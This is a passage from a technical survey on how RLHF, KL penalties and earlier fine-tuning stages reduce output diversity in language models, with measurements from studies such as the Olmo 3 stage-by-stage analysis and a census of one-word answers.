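
A policy that matches the survey gives up 57% of the gain, or 0.57 units of reward. If people compared one answer from this policy with one from a policy that always answers A, and split their votes evenly when the answers were the same, they would choose the always-A policy's answer 62% of the time.

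Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gives up less than 1% of the gain in reward, but it also preserves little diversity, since A still makes up 99.2% of the output. The percentage of the gain lost also depends on the starting point. If the reference model already matched the survey, keeping that match would mean giving up all of the available gain, although the loss would still be 0.57 units.

### The cost in agreement

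Agreement is easier to interpret than reward, which is an abstract unit. Always answering A agrees with the 55% of people who chose A. Under proportional match, someone who chose A sees A 55% of the time, someone who chose B sees B 20% of the time, and so on. The average agreement is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 37.5%. Proportional match therefore lowers agreement by 17.5 percentage points if each person sees one answer.

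The comparison reverses when people see two answers instead of one. The always-A policy gives the same answer both times, so 55% of people still see the one they chose. Under proportional match, 57% see it at least once in two answers and 75% in four. The better policy for users therefore depends on whether they usually take the first answer or ask for several.

Neither average reward nor average agreement registers that the always-A policy never satisfies the other 45% of people.

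### Reward and entropy in reasoning models

The most precise measurements of the link between reward and diversity come from models trained on problems with checkable answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding, with no KL penalty. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and accuracy rose as it fell. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

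Let H be the average entropy of the model's choice of next token. One formula with two fitted constants, a and b, described the whole of each run:

accuracy = b − a × exp(H).

Since exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model chooses among at each position, the formula implies that accuracy falls by a fixed amount for each additional effective choice. It also implies that accuracy can rise no higher than b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy falls to zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

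This apparently fixed trade-off between diversity and reward describes only runs in which nobody intervened to maintain entropy. When Cui and colleagues added a KL penalty towards the reference model, entropy stayed stable but accuracy fell. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005 also kept entropy stable, but did not improve on other methods. A coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode.

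A more selective penalty raised both entropy and accuracy. According to the derivation behind it, entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also have the highest advantage. A tiny fraction of tokens caused most of this fall, so the KL penalty applied only to those tokens, at most 0.2% of the total, and was measured from the policy that had generated the samples. Once entropy in ordinary training had levelled off, entropy with the penalty was more than ten times higher. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

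Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found further exceptions in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dipped and then hovered around that level, yet accuracy on a competition-maths benchmark kept rising and ended higher than in a run with no bonus. The correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy over the course of training also varied by task, at −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following one.

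So ordinary training can reduce entropy much more than its accuracy gains require. However, these studies measure uncertainty about the next token, and a model can be uncertain about wording while giving the same answer every time. Their rewards also came from answer checkers, which don't give a correct answer a lower score for being unpopular.

### Variety among correct answers

A planning experiment shows the loss from a KL penalty more directly. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a random network of 100 points. They first fine-tuned it on example routes, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any valid route. To measure diversity, they sampled 100 routes for each pair of start and end points and counted the distinct valid ones.

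Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but ended up giving only one route for each. With a penalty, it kept many routes but made more mistakes, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. On pairs it had not trained on, the unpenalised model's accuracy eventually fell as its outputs lost their diversity. The penalty prevented much of this overfitting but also limited how far accuracy on new pairs could rise.

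In the unpenalised run, diversity kept falling after accuracy had reached 100%. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that this is expected. Once the policy has stopped making invalid moves, each further step of ordinary policy-gradient training moves it, on average, no closer to an even spread over the valid moves and usually further away. The reward is already at its maximum by then, so losing diversity does not increase it.

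The penalty lowers accuracy because the reference model makes mistakes, and staying close to it preserves some of them along with its variety. The loss can be small. Suppose that each whole answer receives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and that 80% of the reference model's answers are correct. The closed-form target is then correct 92% of the time at β = 1, 97% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at β = 0.2. At every β, it keeps the reference model's mixture of correct answers.

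On contested questions, however, the more probability a model puts on a minority answer, the lower its expected reward. The planning result therefore applies only to answers that people like about equally.

### Comparing methods at equal reward or equal diversity

A single training run gives one level of reward and one level of diversity. If method X ends with more diversity and less reward than method Y, X may have optimised less, and Y might have matched it if its developers had stopped training earlier. Giving both methods the same β or the same number of steps doesn't solve this problem, just as it didn't for the different divergences discussed earlier.

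Researchers can compare methods more fairly by varying the strength of each one, plotting reward against diversity, and checking the curves at the same reward or diversity. Slocum and colleagues did this for soft preference learning.

Single runs are also noisy. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with a new algorithm and with PPO, using a range of penalty coefficients. In theory, the highest attainable reward never falls as the KL grows, but the measured reward on held-out prompts went up and down, which they attribute to training noise. Comparing only two such runs could therefore be misleading about how reward changes with KL.

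The two algorithms had very similar curves overall, but GPT-4o mini preferred the new algorithm's responses at every penalty coefficient tested. The margins of error were wide because the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset. If the preference is real, two policies can have the same reward and KL and still differ in quality.

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses matched comparisons for image generation. The image model starts from random noise and removes it in 20 steps. The method first trains only 5 of these steps and adds the rest in stages. During training, it also abandons unpromising images early and branches the promising ones. The reward is the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt.

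At matched diversity, iADD's images fitted their prompts better than those of two earlier methods, for both common and rare prompts. iADD was also tested on arranging furniture in three-dimensional rooms. At matched reward, its rate of colliding objects was 59%, compared with 63% and 64% for the earlier methods and 54% before training. Separately, the next table compares iADD with newer methods on prompts about animals. The third column summarises the whole trade-off curve, and the last gives the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt. Higher is better in every column.

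| Method | CLIP score | Inception score | Area under the trade-off curve | Distance within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 39% | 0.762 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 1.292 | 44% | 0.745 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 84% | 0.769 |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 1.294 | 73% | 0.778 |

iADD has a much better trade-off curve between reward and diversity than DanceGRPO, since combining iADD with GRPO gave more of both than DanceGRPO did (third column). The first two columns alone don't show this, because DanceGRPO has slightly more reward and iADD has more diversity, so they could be two points on the same curve.

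The advantage in diversity is less certain than the area suggests. Neupane and colleagues measured diversity with the Inception score, which also rises when images are easier to recognise. The distance within a prompt is closer to aggregate diversity, and on that measure DanceGRPO and iADD differ by less than 1%. Neupane and colleagues also changed the training schedule, not the strength of a KL penalty. Their results show that two methods can lose different amounts of diversity for the same reward, so a poor trade-off in one experiment may be due to the training method.

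### When the lost reward has no value

These losses are all measured in the reward that the developer optimised. If that reward is a proxy, some of the lost reward doesn't reflect anything people want. For example, restraint that keeps a policy from passing the peak in gold reward that Gao and colleagues describe gives up only proxy reward.

A second argument applies even before the peak. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that varied answers are the rational response when the developer doesn't know which reward is right. This can happen when a prompt doesn't reveal what the user wants, or when several reward models disagree.

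Even when the reward is uncertain, a policy that gives one answer and is scored by the average of the possible rewards does best by always giving the answer with the highest average. Their method therefore draws several answers, picks one of the possible reward functions at random, and scores the set by its best answer under that function, so repeating an answer adds nothing to the score.

In the simplest case, each of m equally likely reward functions rewards exactly one answer, and no two reward the same one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues prove that when two or more answers are drawn, the best policy gives all m answers equally often. This variety does not lower the average reward, because each answer is right with probability 1/m.

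When some reward functions are more likely than others, variety does lower the average reward per answer. Their formula for this case applies to the survey if we treat each person's choice as a reward function that accepts only that choice.

| Answers per set | A | B | C | D | Agreement, one answer | Agreement, best of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 55% |
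| 2 | 73% | 26% | 1% | 0% | 46% | 60% |
| 4 | 47% | 26% | 19% | 7% | 35% | 76% |

For sets of four answers, the best policy is close to the survey's proportions, and matching those proportions exactly reaches 75%, within 1 point of the optimum. With larger sets, the best policy approaches an even split. The argument therefore supports variety whenever users look at several answers, but it supports proportional matching only as an approximation, and only for sets of about four.

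In experiments, the new method produced varied answers without lowering accuracy. One experiment trained a model on maths problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, whereas the new method covered all four ranges and solved as many problems. Another experiment used eight judges that each rewarded one particular answer, with six, three or only one of them rewarding the correct answer. The new method handled the bad judges better than ordinary training did.

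A developer with a single reward model can't use this method as it stands, because the method needs disagreement that a single reward has already averaged away. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues point out that, with one reward function, repeating a single answer is always among the best policies, even when training scores sets of answers. Their argument gives a reason to accept a lower score on that reward, but the variety has to come from some other form of restraint.

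### When restraint lowers welfare

The loss from restraint can also be far larger than the learned reward indicates. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. They also assume that each person chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the person's utilities multiplied by a constant s as the rewards. This constant measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is not the penalty coefficient. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

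A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve within the KL cap, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The definition takes the worst case over all populations and reference policies, and a distortion of 1 is perfect.

Some distortion is unavoidable even without a cap. Suppose a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest, while everyone else gets a small utility from every answer except the special one. For the right size of minority, every comparison splits 50 to 50. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is special, even though the special answer's average utility is about s/2 times that of the others, or 2.3 times at s = 4.6. People's choices become less sensitive to differences in utility as those differences grow, so a strong preference counts for less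 than it should. For the same reason, the 57% of the reward gain that proportional match gives up may not be a 57% loss of welfare.

With a KL cap, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in s. The proof constructs an example with three answers, a, b and c. The next table shows this construction with s = 5 and a minority of 3%.

| Answer | Utility to the 97% | Utility to the 3% | Average utility | Chance of beating c |
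|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Nearly all of people's comparisons involve c, so the reward model learns about a and b almost entirely from how often each beats c. It gives b the higher reward, even though a would beat b in 71% of direct comparisons.

The reference policy gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c. A cap of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, is too small to make c common but large enough to move all the probability from a to b. Optimisation makes this move, and average utility falls from the reference policy's 0.112 to 0.03. The best policy within the cap would give a and achieve 0.194, which is 6.5 times the 0.03 that optimisation achieves. If s = 10, the majority gets a utility of 0.1 from a, and the minority is 3 people in 10,000, the same construction gives a ratio of about 330.

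Without the cap, the policy would have moved to c, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. The cap confines it to two answers whose rewards are in the wrong order. Since a KL penalty is equivalent to a cap of some size, it can cause the same problem.

The harm a penalty does depends on its strength. If nearly every comparison involves c, the fitted reward is 0.12 higher for b than for a. Average utility is then 0.107 at a penalty coefficient of 1, 0.069 at 0.1 and 0.03 at 0.01, as long as c is rare enough in the reference to stay negligible. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference and does little damage. The worst outcome comes from a penalty strong enough to exclude c but too weak to preserve the mixture of a and b.

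The example is a worst case that requires people to compare answers very different from those the reference policy gives. In the standard recipe, the same fine-tuned model produces both sets of answers, so such a large mismatch is less likely. It could still arise if a developer reuses old comparisons for a new model. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the two distributions are the same, the distortion can be at least about s for large s, but they leave open how much larger it can be.

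They also show that the cap alone does not account for the distortion. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single reward and looks for a policy that no other policy within the same cap would beat on average. Its distortion is at most about s/2, or 2.5 in the example with s = 5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds for any reference policy and any strength of KL penalty, as long as the policy is compared only with policies no further from the reference than it is.

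## How much diversity the reward step removes, compared with earlier training

A penalty, a cap or an early stop can preserve only the variety a model still has when optimisation against the reward begins. The most complete stage-by-stage measurements come from the Olmo 3 models. Supervised fine-tuning removed more of their variety than learning from preferences did, and the final reinforcement learning stage had little further effect on it. But the rewards in that last stage came from answer checkers, so a learned reward could have a different effect.

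### Early evidence from summarisation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared the reward step with fine-tuning in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons. They then used the reward model to train the fine-tuned model with PPO at β = 0.05 and, separately, to pick the best of 16 summaries generated by the fine-tuned model.

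Variety per prompt is how much 16 summaries of the same post differ from each other, averaged over 500 posts. Variety across prompts is how much summaries of different posts differ, using one summary of each post. It is low if a model writes in much the same way whatever the post is about.

PPO's summaries of the same post varied much less than the fine-tuned model's in both wording and meaning, although a measure of logical disagreement showed no real difference. Across prompts, PPO lost only a little variety. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and was about as varied across prompts as the fine-tuned model, or more so, so the reward model alone can't explain PPO's loss across prompts. GPT-4 also rated best-of-16's summaries above PPO's, so a developer who can generate 16 samples per answer has reason to prefer selection over training on this task. However, the main per-prompt comparison,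 where a missing minority answer would show up, leaves out best-of-16.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a larger penalty preserves diversity, training with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Raising β generally made the summaries worse and less varied. This contradicts the closed-form target, which approaches the more varied fine-tuned model as β grows. The cause must therefore lie in how training proceeded, though they don't identify it. The sweep covers only one task and one model.

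A stronger penalty worked better in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trained a theorem prover with GRPO. At the default setting, training reduced the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 prevented that decline, but the model did little better than before training, probably because rare correct proofs still didn't become more likely. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue from their planning experiments that a penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is capable but hinders learning when it is weak. That could explain why penalties help in some studies and hurt in others, but not why a larger penalty would reduce variety.

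The evidence from Kirk and colleagues has two gaps. They found no meaningful differences in diversity among models trained to follow general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. They also compared the PPO-trained model with the fine-tuned model, not the pretrained one, so they could not tell how much diversity fine-tuning had already removed.

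### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the earlier losses too. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. All of them descend from the same pretrained model:

- The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
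- The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model. They had a second round of fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. The table shows changes in the average distance between the responses' embeddings, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

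| Models | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

DPO, the preference-training stage, removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct, or 37% of what remained after fine-tuning. It removed only 4 points from Think, or 11% of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to fine-tuning, which had left Think with little diversity to lose. Think's small loss is therefore not evidence that preference training is harmless.

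The fine-tuning data also had a large effect on diversity. Instruct's second round of fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the first round had removed, probably because its examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety not to fine-tune on the outputs of only one or two models.

The reinforcement learning results are much weaker evidence about learned rewards, because this stage had no KL penalty and used verifiable rewards, which don't favour popular answers over other correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a penalty let the Think models recover some answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But they had no matching run with a penalty, and Instruct lost another 5 points when trained with the same method.

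RL-Zero kept its diversity, but its outputs were worse than those of Instruct and Think. On GSM8K's word problems, its models answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language-model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the pretrained model's about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero may have stayed varied partly because it improved so little. The loss of diversity also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the original diversity, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

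### Wrong answers and right ones

Some of the lost diversity was wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among only the correct responses. If the whole loss came from removing errors, this figure would not fall.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable formats | 83% |
| Maths | 57–64% |
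| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost diversity came from incorrect answers, while on the instruction-following task most of it came from acceptable ones. Contested questions have no answer key, so this method can't separate the two kinds of loss for them. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. In creative writing, both Think and Instruct lost about 63%, though the judge clearly preferred their stories.

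The responses often became more varied in wording as they became more alike in meaning. For Think's stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only vocabulary would have concluded that diversity was improving. Embedding distance, however, doesn't show which views disappeared. On PRISM, Think's responses still contradicted each other often, which could mean that several views survived or that the model was inconsistent.

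### How far the pattern extends

One-word answers give a simpler measure of diversity that needs no embeddings. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, sampled each training stage of three open models 20 times on each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree". The table shows the average entropy of the answers as an effective number of answers.

| Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
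|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Fine-tuning removes the most diversity in every row. These figures overstate its effect, because a pretrained model often continues the text instead of answering, and its irrelevant words count as variety. To exclude those words, Parikh compared the probabilities the models gave to about six common answers in each category. The pretrained models already ranked the answer most popular among language models first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share.

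In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether fine-tuning creates a model's preference for one answer or reveals a preference it already had. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. Asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model favoured one image for each, although none of these images appeared in the training examples. They then added one example per topic that compared it to food, such as time to a sandwich. The model didn't learn the new images, and 48% of its metaphors about time still compared it to a river. Its answers changed only when the training data contained five to seven copies of an unusual metaphor.

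This suggests that many of the favourite answers come from pretraining. Broader data could still help, since a developer can include far more than one example of each neglected answer, and Instruct regained variety after fine-tuning on millions of examples.

In a different family of models, preference training reduced diversity more than fine-tuning did. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA and counted how often all ten fell into one group of similar responses. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, this happened on 0% of questions after pretraining, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training with DPO. Average token entropy fell by 0.12 nats during fine-tuning and 0.28 during DPO. On Tülu 3, the rate was only 0.5% at the end of training. Liu counts only complete collapse, so answers to other questions could also have become much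 less varied. Still, the Zephyr result shows that fine-tuning isn't always the main cause of lost diversity.

### Staying close to a narrow reference

In standard RLHF, the fine-tuned model is the reference policy, so a KL penalty preserves the balance of answers that fine-tuning produced. Suppose a pretrained model matches the four-option survey's shares of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and fine-tuning shifts them to 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%. The effective number of answers falls from 3.2 to 1.5 before preference training starts. Whatever the value of β, the KL penalty can at best keep option A at 90%, not return it to 55%.

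Soft preference learning could in theory restore most of the lost diversity. With a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus and 0.1 on closeness to the reference model, its optimal policy gives the four outputs probabilities of 63%, 17%, 12% and 8%.

Measuring the policy's divergence from the pretrained model, rather than the fine-tuned one, would give it a more varied reference, but the pretrained model sometimes fails to answer the question at all. A less drastic option is to broaden the fine-tuning data before preference training.

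### Giving the other view on request

Limiting optimisation can also preserve a model's ability to express a view it doesn't give by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. Each training run favoured one side. They then tested the models on new questions, with and without an explicit instruction to answer from a particular side.

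Fine-tuning alone made the models choose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, they increasingly gave that side's answer even when told to take the other. In DPO and RLHF, models trained with a weaker KL penalty lost more of their ability to switch sides when told to, after the same number of steps. This is direct evidence that restraining the reward step can preserve this useful ability, although Dierking and colleagues deliberately used a one-sided training signal, and most of their runs treated the preferences as unanimous.

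The model failed mostly on questions where it could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Training it further on that task alone restored much of the lost ability and left its default answers mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to repair this loss without limiting the reward step.

### How much is only a change of format?

Chat models often put several views into one long answer, as Lake and colleagues found with Llama 2, so comparing separate samples can exaggerate the loss of variety. Some of the loss also requires no training. When Lake and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama 2 a prompt containing three example questions with good answers, average word overlap between its responses to contested questions rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model. On a second set of open-ended questions, it rose from 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.34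 for the chat model. The prompt alone therefore produced about a third of the increase in overlap in the first case and more than half in the second.

Given better examples and a summary of the chat model's answer, the pretrained model could produce responses that closely resembled that answer. Lake and colleagues take this as evidence that later training mostly selects from what the pretrained model can already do.

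But combining views doesn't explain all uniform output. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions had a higher overlap (0.45) than Llama 2 Chat's, even though they averaged only 98 words, less than a quarter of the length. The Llama comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward step, because the chat model had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF. Lake and colleagues also warn that their method can't detect perspectives missing from the pretrained model.

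### A challenge from moral reasoning

Preserving variety may not improve measured quality, even where several answers are defensible. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared FlowRL with four methods that maximise reward, and expected FlowRL to do better on moral dilemmas. FlowRL trains the policy to give each response with probability proportional to exp(c × reward), where c is a constant. The benchmark, MoReBench, has one set of real-world dilemmas and another that requires reasoning within a named ethical theory. The table gives the score for a single response, out of 1.

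| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Llama-3.1-8B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, theories | Llama-3.1-8B, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO, a reward-maximising method, beat FlowRL in every column. To explain this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues mapped 500 high-scoring responses per question by meaning. In the six cases they show, high-scoring responses to maths problems formed several clusters, while those to moral dilemmas mostly formed a single cluster. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. Six sampled responses from three methods, including FlowRL, all recommended writing an honest but constructive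 review and talking to the brand privately.

The comparison is weaker evidence against diversity than the scores suggest. DAPO's lead may have little to do with maximising reward, because DAPO also changes how training clips updates and selects samples, and FlowRL beat both PPO and GRPO in every column. The scores measure the quality of individual responses, even when the researchers averaged eight of them, so a varied set earned no credit for variety. A small judge model assigned the rewards using expert-written rubrics, which give points for things like weighing everyone's interests. Such a rubric can favour one careful compromise even when people disagree about what the blogger should do. The study also covers only one benchmark and one distribution-matching method.

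A later version, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment". It recommends checking which answers the evaluator rewards before choosing a method.

### The same answers from different models

Parikh's census suggests that a person who finds one assistant repetitive often won't get more variety by switching to another. He put his 96 prompts to 105 models, normally eight times each. *Oak* accounted for 95% of the trees and *hammer* for 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

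People gave more varied answers than models. Across 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's first responses. In 14 of those categories, Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer, so that repetition within a model could not affect the result. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. When models didn't give the most common answer, they usually gave the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

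Limiting how hard each model is optimised may not make different models' outputs less alike. If developers start from reference policies that tend to produce the same answers, strong KL penalties will preserve that tendency in every model. Settings outside the reward step also affect diversity. Of 25 models that let users switch off reasoning before the answer, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

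Later training can still make a model's answers differ from those of other models. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. V3.2's answers were also much less typical of other models. About two-thirds of this difference in typicality disappeared when Parikh requested each model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, so it came more from how widely V3.2 sampled than from a change in its most likely answers.

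The census covers choices that most people probably don't feel strongly about, and its human data come from American students around 2004. It doesn't show that models agree as closely on contested questions.
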